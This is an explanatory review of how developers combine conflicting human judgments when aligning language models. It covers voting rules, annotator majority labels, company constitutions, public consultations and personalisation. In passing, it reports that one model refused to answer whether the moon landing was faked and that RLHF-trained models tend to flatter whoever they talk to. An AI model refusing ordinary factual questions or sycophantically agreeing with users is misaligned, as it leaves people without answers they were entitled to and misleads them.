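A developer can also leave the language model as it is and put its answers to a vote. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a system in which the language model writes several candidate answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Changing the rule requires no retraining. Freedman prefers instant runoff because near-copies of an answer don't affect its result.

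To test the system, Freedman simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Each juror had weights on six moral values, such as care, equality and respect for authority, drawn from distributions Freedman wrote by hand. The system estimated each juror's weights from 20 comparisons, and the estimated weights gave the same order as the true weights for 86% to 91% of answer pairs. Juries of 30 then voted on answers to three questions. The table shows, by number, which answer won most often over 200 random juries.

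| Question | 16th century | 20th century | 21st century | Mixed jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 | 8 | 3 | Plurality and runoff: 6. Borda and Copeland: 8 |
| Marriage | 4 | 6 | Borda: 1. Others: 9 | Plurality and runoff: 4. Borda and Copeland: 6 |
| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | Plurality and runoff: 9. Borda and Copeland: 4 | 3 |

All four rules chose the same answer in seven of the nine cases with jurors from a single century, but in only one of the three cases with mixed juries. With the mixed jury on gender equality and marriage, the two rules that rely on first choices picked the 16th century's answer, while the two that compare every pair of answers picked the 20th century's. If a third of the jurors have similar views and the rest scatter their votes, that third can win on first choices. Pairwise rules instead favor an answer that many jurors rank fairly high.

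Whether the rules agree depends on whether the most popular first choice is also a good compromise. Disagreement among jurors was not enough to split the rules. The 20th-century jurors' rankings had almost no correlation with one another (0.08 or 0.09 on average, where 1 means identical rankings), yet all four rules agreed on every question. The 21st-century jurors agreed far more, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.50, but the rules split on two questions out of three.

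The winner also depended on which jurors were drawn. For the mixed jury on marriage, the most frequent winner won only 47% of the time under plurality and 41% under instant runoff, so most draws of 30 jurors from the same population produced some other winner. Because the experiment used three questions and invented jurors, these results illustrate how the rules can diverge but don't show how often they would.

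### When the judge chooses the weights

Anyone can inspect a jury's voting rule, but developers often ask a single language model to score an answer on everyone's behalf, which hides the rule inside the model. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, using travel plans for groups of two to eight people who want different things. They treat the score as a weighted sum of how satisfied each person would be, so the model can go wrong by misjudging someone's satisfaction or by changing the weight each person gets.

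Weighting errors change the score only if people's satisfaction differs. If the judge moves 0.1 of the weight from someone with a satisfaction of 0.9 to someone with 0.3, the score drops by 0.06, but it would not change if both were equally satisfied. Zheng and colleagues prove that the variance of the score contains separate terms for the two kinds of error, provided the errors are independent.

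To measure the errors, the researchers rewrote each of 60 plans in 55 ways that kept its content, for example by discussing the travellers in a different order. Three language models scored every version. For plans of medium or high quality, the variance in scores between versions of the same plan rose from 0.59 with two travellers to 1.10 with eight. The researchers then had one judge, Gemini 3 Flash, report a satisfaction and a weight for each traveller. With eight travellers, the variance was 0.96 under the judge's own weights and 0.72 when they replaced those with equal weights and kept the same satisfaction estimates.

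Much of the instability therefore comes from estimating satisfaction, and the drifting weights explained only 2% to 7% of the variance. The weights can still matter in individual cases, because with eight travellers, one version in twenty had its score shifted by at least 38% of the typical spread between versions. Many training methods reinforce answers that score above their batch's average, so errors in the scores can reward the wrong plan. By the paper's formula, if the errors are as large as the real differences in a batch of eight, a plan one standard deviation above average gets the wrong signal about 14% of the time.

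Zheng and colleagues propose DecomPR, which fixes each person's weight before the judge receives any plan, based on how much that person is likely to have to give up, and estimates each person's satisfaction separately. Equal weights would be just as stable, but they reject that option because some travellers have much stricter needs than others.

### Groups and the people in them

Most of these experiments score groups, and members of the simulated groups are designed to have the same taste, whereas real groups are less uniform. Ali and colleagues also trained separate models on ratings from different kinds of people. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 points higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.6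 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. These differences are smaller than the gap between averaging the ratings and taking a majority vote.

Within each of these groups, though, people agreed only weakly about toxicity. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance, ranged from 0.33 to 0.44. A model trained only on liberals' ratings must therefore override many liberals' judgments, which a comparison of group averages would not show. The aggregation rule also had its largest effects in experiments designed to give groups opposite preferences, such as brief versus long answers. Real groups' preferences may overlap much more.

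To test whether training preserves individual judgments, researchers could hold back some of each person's choices and check the trained model against them, one person at a time. In Ali and colleagues' study, each participant rated only five responses, which is too few for this test. The Community Alignment data has about 57 comparisons from each annotator and could support it, at least for people whose choices are consistent enough to predict.

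## Cases: how developers and public consultations have combined judgments

Unlike researchers who compare aggregation rules, companies that train commercial models choose a rule indirectly, when they decide how many people to pay for labels, which labels to throw away and who approves the document that describes good behaviour.

### Labels from paid annotators

Researchers give different accounts of how developers treat comparison labels. Xiao and colleagues, who proved the one-label theorem, treat a single label per comparison as normal. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments keep only the majority vote and discard the split as noise, which leads to the Copeland rule. Both accounts may be correct, but for different companies.

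The most specific figures date from 2022. OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, reported that most comparisons were labelled by only one contractor each, to save money, and that its training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anthropic's paper on a helpful and harmless assistant reported about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers. Companies now publish much more about the behaviour they want than about their labels. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company tries to keep the exact training recipe out of the Spec, its public description of intended model behaviour, because the recipe may change while the intended behaviour doesn't. Outsiders can therefore read the target without learning how the company combines the labels behind it.

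Even at the older 73% agreement rate, majority voting shrinks the minority's share of the recorded labels. If every comparison divides people in the same proportion, 73% agreement between two random labellers implies a split of about 84 to 16. With one label per comparison, the minority's view is recorded 16% of the time, in line with its share of people. Collecting three labels and keeping the majority's choice makes the data more consistent but reduces the minority's share to 7%, and five labels reduce it to 3%.

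Some developers drop disputed comparisons. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment datasets that filter out examples with low agreement, and argues that this teaches models to imitate a consensus that doesn't exist. If three people label each pair and the developer keeps only unanimous verdicts, 73% of the pairs that divide people 90–10 remain, but only 28% of those that divide them 60–40. The model then gets the least guidance on the questions people disagree about most, and relies on whatever it learned elsewhere.

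Someone has to choose the annotators before any rule can combine their judgments. Conitzer and colleagues list the usual sources as crowdwork platforms such as Mechanical Turk, contractors hired through firms such as Upwork and Scale AI, and purpose-built websites. People who are not chosen have no weight under any rule, even one that treats all the annotators fairly.

A developer can also have a model do the labelling. Anthropic has Claude rank responses by how well they fit the company's constitution and uses these rankings to train later models. Any disagreements among people then have to be settled earlier, when Anthropic writes the constitution.

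### Targets that a company writes

Anthropic published its current constitution in January 2026 and treats it as the final authority on how Claude should behave, so all other training should be consistent with it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five people by name as authors, along with several Claude models and many other contributors. The company also asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for feedback. OpenAI involves its staff more widely. Any employee may comment on the Model Spec or propose a change, dozens have written parts of it, and a group drawn from many departments approves the final text.

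These documents seem to fit the technical definition of dictatorial if we count the company as one voter among millions, because its preference prevails on every question the document covers, whatever everybody else prefers. OpenAI replies that it has made many changes because of public feedback. That matters in practice but doesn't affect the definition, since the company still prevails whenever it and the public continue to disagree.

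There is a decent case against the label, though. To start with, a company isn't an individual. If each of the people who approve a change to the Model Spec can block it, they form something closer to an oligarchy in Gibbard's sense, and the authors have to aggregate their own judgments before anyone else's come into it. (OpenAI says that real consensus is often possible among its staff once they write the tradeoffs down precisely.)

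The company also may not belong among the voters. If only the public's judgments count, there is no dictator, because no member of the public always gets their way. The result stays the same whatever they think. Social choice theorists call a rule like this imposed. In one respect it is worse than a dictatorship, which at least respects unanimity, because an imposed target can contradict a preference that every member of the public shares.

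The documents also leave some questions to users. OpenAI divides the Model Spec into hard rules, which neither users nor the businesses that build on its models can override, and defaults, which they can. Someone who wants a blunter tone or a different point of view can ask for it, replacing the company's judgment with their own. The aggregation problem therefore mostly disappears for users who know they can change the defaults, but it remains for the hard rules and for the many users who never change a default.

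"Imposed" therefore seems the better word for the hard rules, and "dictatorial" is a loose way of making the same complaint. Anthropic has made the complaint itself, writing in *Collective Constitutional AI* that a small number of developers set most of the values in AI models, with little opportunity for the public to weigh in. Anyone can now read and criticise Anthropic's constitution, but Lawfare, a website on law and security, treats it as an open question whether those who examine the document will ever have real authority to amend it.

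Neither word indicates how much of people's judgment is preserved. An author who happens to think as most people do will preserve much of it without consulting anyone. Finding out how much requires asking the public, which both companies have tried to do.

### Collective Constitutional AI

The best-documented attempt is an experiment that Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, after screening out people who knew nothing about generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things". Participants could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote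 on 30 statements before adding one.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks, and proposals that written principles can't carry out, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. Editing rather than voting therefore eliminated about three quarters of the submissions, although many were repeats.

The votes then went through a rule called group-aware consensus. Software placed the participants on a two-dimensional map according to how they had voted, and a clustering method divided them into two groups, of 708 and 386 people. (These add up to more than the 1,002 recruits.) A statement's score is the share of the first group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the second:

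score = (agreement in group A) × (agreement in group B)

The researchers accepted statements from the highest score downwards until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. This put the cutoff at 0.723. Here is how the rule would treat three invented statements, given groups of those sizes:

| Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone together | Score | Accepted? |
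|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 88% | 88% | 0.77 | Yes |
| 100% | 66% | 88% | 0.66 | No |
| 80% | 95% | 85% | 0.76 | Yes |

The first two statements have the same overall support, but the second is excluded because all its dissenters belong to the smaller group. The third is included with less support than the second. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That understates how strict it was, because a statement needed the agreement of at least 72% of each group to pass, and a plain majority vote would have let in many more.

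The protection covers only the groups that the software finds. If 10% of people reject a statement and are spread evenly over both groups, the score is 0.81 and the statement passes. If the same 10% formed a third group, their unanimous rejection would make the score zero. So a minority's veto depends on whether its members vote alike on enough other statements for the software to group them together.

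Chance also affected which statements were included. The 38,252 votes were spread over 275 statements, an average of at most 139 each, with perhaps 49 from the smaller group. With so few votes, a typical score is uncertain by about 0.05 either way. The median score was 0.70, just under the cutoff, so a new sample of Americans would probably have added and removed a good number of statements.

The rule removed most of the contested statements, as designed. The researchers had marked eight of their 21 opening statements as potentially controversial, and only one of these, which opposes conspiracy theories, has a close counterpart in the finished constitution. The constitution leaves out both the statement putting the common good above individual rights and the one putting individual liberty above collective welfare. It also leaves out protecting free speech, prioritising marginalised communities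 and supporting democracy. The model was left to handle these matters with whatever it had learned elsewhere.

The researchers merged overlapping statements and reworded the rest as instructions, which left 75 principles. Merging can change how much weight an idea gets. Constitutional AI, the training method they used, draws principles from the list to judge and revise answers, so an idea that appears six times can influence training more often than one that appears once. After the merging, every principle counted equally, whether its score was 0.96 or barely above the cutoff. Some principles conflict, and nobody voted on how to resolve the conflicts. For example, one principle is to choose the response most likely to go along with questions "without filter", and another rules out advice on unlawful acts.

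Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's constitution and the other using Anthropic's own. They scored almost the same on tests of knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test. It was also more likely to answer factual questions that sound controversial. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept that it happened, while the other model refused to answer.

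Huang and colleagues also compared the models' answers to political survey questions with those of Americans from very conservative to very liberal. The model trained on the public's principles matched every group slightly less well than the company's model did, by two to three percentage points. They think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, which people answering surveys seldom do. The model gave the public the impartiality it had asked for, but by the standard of distribution matching it preserved a little less of the public's views.

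The study compares principles written by the public with principles written by the company, not one aggregation rule with another. The researchers could have applied a majority or proportional rule to the same votes. They also mention keeping every statement and sampling each one more or less often according to its score, but they didn't train a model that way. They have published the votes, so others could at least see which principles each rule selects.

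Repeating the exercise for Anthropic's current constitution would be harder. The older one was a list of separate principles, which people can vote on one at a time. The company has since moved to long explanations of its reasons, and voting on each sentence would not produce a coherent argument.

### Consultations since 2025

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared public judgments with the company's own Model Spec. About 1,000 people from 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements with the model were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

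An 80% agreement rate is high for a document the public didn't write, but it is an average, so some participants may have agreed far less often. The rate also depends on the model used as the ranker. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interprets the Spec. If so, part of the agreement comes from preferences learned in that training.

The company turned the disagreements into proposed amendments in two ways. In the first, a reasoning model looked for patterns, drafted changes, and kept those that brought the ranker closer to the crowd's rankings. When people disagree over a pair of answers, a change scores best if it matches the larger group's preference, so this method tends to favour the majority. In the second, a researcher read the responses, drafted changes, and had a model check whether participants' written reasons supported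 them. This method caught subtler points, such as indirect signs of suicidal intent, but it needs a person to read the responses.

Neither method determined which changes OpenAI made. Staff reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, existing plans, and risks that participants had no reason to consider, such as mass political persuasion. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside, and said that changes to its highest-ranking rules were the least likely to be adopted. It didn't ask participants to review the final wording. In the previous part's terms, the public could only suggest changes, which the company could veto.

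OpenAI chose to work on widely shared preferences and left disagreement for later research, so people who disagreed with the rest of the crowd had little chance of influencing the text. Its researchers returned to this disagreement in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). The same participants had also rated criteria for a good answer to each prompt, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could write their own. The researchers released the results in two versions. The full version keeps about 15 criteria per prompt, including ones that contradict each other. The core version keeps up to four compatible criteria, chosen for the highest average ratings.

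In an example from Hitzig and colleagues about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list includes one criterion that the model should leave out religious commentary unless the user wants it, and another that it should give the relevant Islamic context. Neither is among the four core criteria. The researchers acknowledge that the core often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives in their sample.

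In the full version, an answer's score is the sum of the average ratings of the criteria it meets, each multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated that criterion. Only the author rated a written-in criterion, so one person who gives their own idea a 10 contributes as much as 16 people who give another idea an average of 5. This gives a lone participant a lot of influence, and it would also reward exaggeration if participants knew the formula.

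This is a rare case in which two ways of combining the same people's judgments can be compared. Nearly a thousand people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts, and the researchers checked both versions against those rankings.

| Compared with | Full version | Core version |
|---|---|---|
| One person's choice between two answers | Just over 60% | Just over 60% |
| The crowd's combined ranking | 75% | 76% |

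Hitzig and colleagues conclude that the core preserves most of the signal. But they made the crowd's ranking by averaging the positions people gave each answer, which is the Borda rule, and this ranking can't show whether the core has dropped a minority view. The new answers were also a weak test. All of them were the crowd's earlier favourite or rewrites of it, so an answer that only a minority wanted had little chance of being included. The gap between the rows is more informative, because it shows that both versions predict the crowd a good deal better than they predict any one of its members.

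Larger consultations have tended to ask more open-ended questions. According to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, the company asked 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI, and many wanted more time for life outside work. Answers like these can inform a company's thinking, but they don't commit it to anything, because no rule connects them to what the model will do.

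### Statements written for a group

In all these exercises people judged statements or answers that already existed, but a language model can also write new options in response to what people say. The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers published in 2024, does this for small groups debating a political question. Each member writes an opinion. One model drafts several statements meant to express the group's common ground, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The Schulze method, a voting rule that always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one, combines the rankings. Members then criticise the winning draft, and the system writes new ones.

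Three like-minded people in a group of five can outvote the other two under the Schulze method, as under any majority rule. The two still have some influence because a prose draft can include a reservation or an exception, and because their criticisms feed into the next round. In the study, successful statements included dissenting voices while respecting the majority's position. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, but this comparison doesn't show whether the Schulze method did better than Borda or a lottery would have.

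It is hard for a single statement to represent people who want opposite things. Generative social choice, which Sara Fish and colleagues proposed in 2023, produces several statements instead. A language model again writes the options, but the rule selects a slate and assigns each statement to an equal share of the participants. With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. The rule aims to ensure that no group of 20 would all be better represented by some other statement than by the ones they were assigned. Conitzer and colleagues mention the method as a way to generate responses that represent people well.

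A slate like this could include both positions on the question that the Polis vote dropped, the common good versus individual liberty, with more statements for the larger side. A developer would still need another rule to turn five statements, some of them conflicting, into one model's behaviour.

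## Surveys and arguments on whether disagreement should be kept

Dropping a minority's judgments is easiest to defend if those judgments are mistakes, or if the minority would have been content with the majority's answer. Studies of how people disagree with one another and with themselves provide evidence on both points.

### How much annotators disagree

When annotators have to pick one of two answers, their choices don't show whether they would have accepted both. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three model-written answers to a prompt as acceptable or not. The 107 prompts covered local controversies, such as the use of Malay in private companies, and three participants judged each prompt. On 85 prompts (79%), more than one answer had the support of at least two of the three participants.

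Chua and colleagues argue that when a target keeps only the top answer, the answers it discards often reflect a different but reasonable view of the question. Their example is the question of when Malaysia became independent. One good answer is 1957, when Malaya became independent, and another is 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

Participants accepted 65% of all the answers they rated. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had several majority-backed answers, so the 79% is weaker evidence of coherent views than the written reasons participants gave.

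Keeping a single answer also overrode few people. In the study, participants accepted the winning answer in 286 of 321 cases (89%), although picking the winner from the same ratings inflates this figure. The single target mostly lost other answers that people would have accepted, which reduces variety but is a milder harm than giving people answers they reject.

People can't accept both sides of some questions. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of Malaysian youth in which 49% supported keeping special privileges for Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48% preferred equal treatment. The privileges had the support of 73% of Malay respondents, while 65% of East Malaysians wanted equal treatment. A model aligned with "Malaysian opinion" on this question would have to take a side or describe the split.

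In PRISM, a 2024 dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, preferences about model behaviour depended on the person and the context. For Community Alignment, the five-country dataset used earlier to compare rules, researchers first ran a large study in the same countries, then favoured the kinds of request on which individuals differed most. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* shows that they also prompted a model to write answers representing diverse values. The data are therefore useful for studying disagreement, but they probably overstate how much people disagree about ordinary requests.

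Measured disagreement can also depend on the language of the prompts. In *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, Korean raters had a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9 on English prompts but only about 0.5 on Korean ones. A developer who checked agreement only in English would have concluded that Korean raters hardly disagree.

### Whether the disagreement is error

*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists three sources of disagreement: badly designed or carelessly done tasks, ambiguous text, and differences in perspective. Better instructions and more careful annotators can fix only the first.

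Carelessness doesn't seem to explain most disagreement among raters. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites work by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another. Disagreement persisted as the researchers collected more ratings, and noise alone could not account for it.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tests the question more directly, using posts that annotators labelled as hateful, offensive or neither. The annotators also highlighted the words that led them to their label. If they disagreed because somebody misread the post, they should have highlighted different words. But among pairs in which one annotator chose "hateful" and the other "offensive", 58% shared more than half of the words that either had highlighted, and some pairs highlighted exactly the same words.

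These annotators saw the same evidence but drew the line between "offensive" and "hateful" in different places. They may hold different values, or the instructions may not have made the distinction clear. A clearer definition would remove disagreement caused by unclear instructions without overriding anybody's values.

### One person, several answers

Individual judgments aren't fixed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each session had 60 choices, and six cases came up twice in every session. The 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, over up to two weeks, changed their answer to the same case 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the patients' advantages were evenly balanced.

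If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, two of their answers to the same question match only about 68% of the time. That is lower than the 73% agreement OpenAI once reported between different labellers, although the kidney cases included some deliberately hard ones. A single label on a hard question is therefore weak evidence of what the labeller thinks. Developers could ask some questions twice to tell a steady minority from undecided people.

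Knowing which answer to preserve is harder when someone changes their mind. Many participants whose answers were fairly stable relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. Their early answers represent them better if they were tired, but their later ones do if they were working out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers need people's reasons as well as their choices to tell which is the case.

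*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) describes two ways in which even a perfectly consistent person may hold views that pairwise comparisons can't record.

Some of a person's priorities concern the whole pattern of a model's decisions. For example, someone may want a model to treat left-wing and right-wing politicians equally harshly. Whether a harsh answer about one politician is right then depends on how the model answers about others, but each comparison shows only one prompt. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons cannot detect the strongest priorities of this kind, even if the developer knows that people may hold them.

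A person's priorities can also conflict. In one of their examples, a runaway trolley will kill either a thousand people or the respondent's mother. The respondent may want both to save as many people as possible and to protect their family, with no settled way to rank the two. A forced choice records a clear preference where there is none. In simulations, letting people report that they were torn or indifferent greatly reduced the number of questions needed to learn their priorities. Bradley-Terry models assume that neither problem exists, so this information is lost before any rule combines one person's judgments with another's.

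### What people consider a fair rule

Another approach is to ask people how they would combine conflicting preferences. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, gave participants three proposals affecting three groups of equal size and asked which was the "best compromise". In one scenario, one proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $101 for two groups and $1 for the third, while another cuts it by $51 for everyone. The first has the larger total (203 against 153), but the second has the larger Nash product (132,651 against 10,201).

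When the sum and the Nash product selected different proposals, people strongly preferred the Nash product's choice. The word "compromise" may have encouraged this, since it suggests that everybody should get something. A max-min rule would also pick the equal split in this scenario, but Moore and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people preferred a higher total to helping the worst-off. People's intuitions therefore seem to lie between maximizing the total and helping the worst-off. The choice between the sum and the product also mattered less often than the debate suggests, because they selected different proposals in only about 17% of scenarios with random amounts.

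People's views of majority-style rules depend on how many people lose and how badly. In *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* (2016), participants were more willing to accept a plurality's decision when the minority was small, and less willing when the decision would harm an individual. *Designing Explanations for Group Recommender Systems* (2021) reports that people prefer different rules for choosing cars or apartments than for choosing restaurants or films. It also describes systems that give more weight to group members whose preferences recently lost out. Proportional Sequential Borda does something similar within a batch, but most rules proposed for training models don't account for whose preferences lost out before.

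*Consensus vs. Dissent* (Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile, 2026), the most recent of these studies, found no single favourite rule. The researchers had 284 people rate restaurant recommendations for fictional groups of five. The rules they considered included the highest total rating, the highest minimum rating, majority voting and taking turns. They also tested a system in which a language model, trained on earlier participants' ratings, picked the rule it predicted people would like best for each group.

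No method stood out as fairer across all groups, but ratings depended on whether members agreed, split into two camps or had one dissenter. The paper reports the highest consensus score for its own system, but its abstract and introduction are inconsistent about whether it also came first for satisfaction or for fairness.

These results suggest that people want the rule to depend on the stakes and the pattern of disagreement. But participants in these studies did not judge rules for a language model's answers, and people may expect something different from a system that serves millions of strangers than from one that picks a restaurant.

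### When pooling finds the truth

The best argument for pooling applies to questions with a right answer. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, from the eighteenth century, if people voting on a yes-or-no question are each independently right with the same probability, above one half, then the majority of a larger group is at least as likely to be right as that of a smaller one, and its probability of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 75% in a group of eleven, and 98% in a group of 101.

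Something similar holds for quantities. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that about 800 visitors to an agricultural fair had guessed the weight of an ox, with a median guess of 1,207 pounds. The true weight was 1,198. Dietrich and List prove a general version (Theorem 4). It assumes that people judge independently, that their judgments have the same probability distribution, and that each person is more likely than not to avoid underestimating and more likely than not to avoid overestimating. Under these assumptions, as the group grows through odd sizes, the chance that the median is exactly right never falls and approaches certainty.

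The theorem's conditions allow individuals to be wrong most of the time. Suppose each person is exactly right 10% of the time, too low 45% and too high 45%. The median is too low only if more than half the group guess too low, which becomes less likely as the group grows. With 101 people, the median is exactly right about 69% of the time, and with 1,001 people more than 99%. The theorem also covers several linked questions at once. Because the true answers are consistent with one another, the inconsistencies that the median can produce in small groups become rare in large ones.

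Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic. Annotators read the same guidelines and often the same websites, so they tend to make the same errors. Some questions also mislead nearly everybody. Their weaker Theorem 5 therefore requires only that people tend to be competent, meaning that situations that help them judge correctly are at least as likely as situations that mislead them to the same degree. Larger groups still do better, but only up to a limit. If people are right 60% of the time on four questions in five, and 40% of the time on the fifth, where the evidence is misleading, one person is right 56% of the time. A very large group is right on 80% of questions, and adding more annotators doesn't help.

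If 60% of a population want blunt answers and 40% want gentle ones, a majority vote among 101 randomly chosen annotators will favour blunt answers 98% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as in the jury theorem, but here the 98% is how often the vote overrides people who haven't made a mistake. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation research, makes the same criticism of majority labels for toxicity and safety, finding that they silence minority views. A 60–40 split doesn't show whether the 40% are wrong or just different, so developers have to decide that from the question itself.

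### Three roles for annotators

Coyne proposes deciding whether to keep disagreement based on why the developer consults annotators. Annotators may apply the designers' own judgment to more cases. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what their community believes. Or they may have authority, in which case their decision binds the developer because of whom they represent, whether or not it is correct.

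Coyne's advice on aggregation concerns whether to record a single verdict or the share of people on each side. The rules in the last column are the ones that seem to fit that advice:

| Role | Coyne's example | What to record | Rules that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers | Whether the model sounds excited or neutral | Usually a verdict | Majority vote, with designers free to overrule it |
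| Evidence about a fact | A medication dose | Usually a verdict | Majority vote or median |
| Evidence about community views | Whether quoting offensive song lyrics is offensive | Shares | Distribution matching or calibrated reward models |
| Authority | Whether to say who won the 2020 US election | Depends on what is fair | Majority vote by default, or proportional rules and floors |

Coyne treats majority rule as a reasonable default partly because people who lose one vote can win others. This reason doesn't apply to people who lose nearly every vote, and they have the strongest claim to a proportional rule or a guaranteed minimum.

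For the annotators to have authority, they must also be a random or representative sample of the public, and the company must agree to follow their decision. OpenAI's 2025 public consultation did not meet the second condition, since its staff chose which proposals to adopt.

Mixing the roles can undermine all of them. When OpenAI recruited labellers for InstructGPT, it tended to reject those who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. This makes sense if labellers stand in for the researchers, but not if the aim is to find out what the public thinks. Coyne also warns that a company could keep control while presenting its labels as the public's decision, and so appear less responsible for the results than it is.

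People will also disagree about which row a question belongs in. Coyne accepts that who won the 2020 election is a matter of fact, but still puts the question of whether a model should state it under authority, because refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy. Many people would reply that a vote should not decide whether a model states a fact. Coyne suggests using the same three roles to settle how to weigh conflicting values, but somebody must then choose a role for that decision.

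### Giving each user a different target

If annotators disagree about values, developers could stop looking for one target. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that a model should learn each user's preferences. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% want caveats, each group can have what it wants, and developers don't need a rule for choosing between them.

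Gârbacea calls the proposal bounded personalisation because some behaviour stays the same for everybody. Style, tone, length and level of expertise can follow the user. Answers on sensitive or value-laden topics can too, but only with safeguards such as letting users see and correct what the model has learned about them. The user's wishes must not affect factual accuracy, safety-critical information or the handling of content that harms other people.

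Evidence that personalisation works is mixed. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% over ordinary models on LaMP, a test of personalised writing and other tasks. In the kidney study, models fitted to each person predicted choices better than one model fitted to everyone, though the models also differed in design. But *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) cites other work in which models without personalisation often did as well or better. Personal models also need stable preferences. In the kidney study, one type of personal model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent participants than for the most consistent.

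Gârbacea replies to several objections. One is cost, and Gârbacea argues that small add-on modules can adapt one shared model and that existing software can serve thousands of them from a single graphics processor. Another is that unstable preferences are a poor guide. Gârbacea answers that some preferences, such as a preferred style, are fairly steady, and that the model should ask when it isn't sure.

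Gârbacea's reply on manipulation is less convincing. A model that knows someone's fears and habits could exploit these to persuade them. Gârbacea responds that imposing the majority's preferences on everyone is also manipulation, but a bland answer that suits someone badly is not comparable to one designed to exploit their weaknesses. The proposed remedies are audits, limits on data collection and users' control over their profiles, all of which depend on companies that may profit from holding users' attention.

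Personalisation could also hide disagreement from users, since someone whose model always agrees with them might never find out that others see a question differently. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that models trained by RLHF already tend to agree with whoever is talking to them, and that these conversations then become training data for the next model. Wu and Bodhwani argue that predicting what one user likes doesn't show that a system represents the range of views in a population. Gârbacea proposes requiring that users still meet a range of views, and notes that many people say they don't want to be trapped in a bubble.

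### Answers that affect other people

Personal targets work only when the user is the main person affected. If a landlord asks for help writing an advertisement that discourages families with children, the landlord's settings can't justify the AI's answer, because the families didn't choose them. Similarly, a hospital's ranking of kidney patients shouldn't depend on which doctor is on duty, just as it shouldn't depend on a new lottery for each case.

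A common rule is necessary in such cases, and Gârbacea proposes to settle its limits through open deliberation that people can contest, as legal systems do. This brings back the aggregation problem for a smaller set of questions, often the hardest ones. People also disagree about what counts as affecting others. For example, a user may see the one-sided political essay they asked for as a matter of taste, while its readers see it as propaganda.

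Personalisation removes many of the disagreements that need no common answer, and developers should probably use it for those, but it gives them no way to settle the rest.

### Whether preferences are the right input

Some researchers object to using preferences as the input, rather than to the rule that aggregates them. In 2024 Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. We don't derive a doctor's duties by averaging what patients say they like, and patients can want things that a good doctor should refuse. Evidence on individual choices partly supports this argument because comparisons can miss a person's views about the overall pattern of decisions and can record a clear preference when the person is torn.

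Flanigan and Si propose keeping comparisons but also asking people directly for their priorities, in text and structured questions, and using those priorities to interpret their choices. A developer could then learn that two people who picked the same answer did so for opposite reasons, or that two people who disagreed share the same priorities but weigh them differently.

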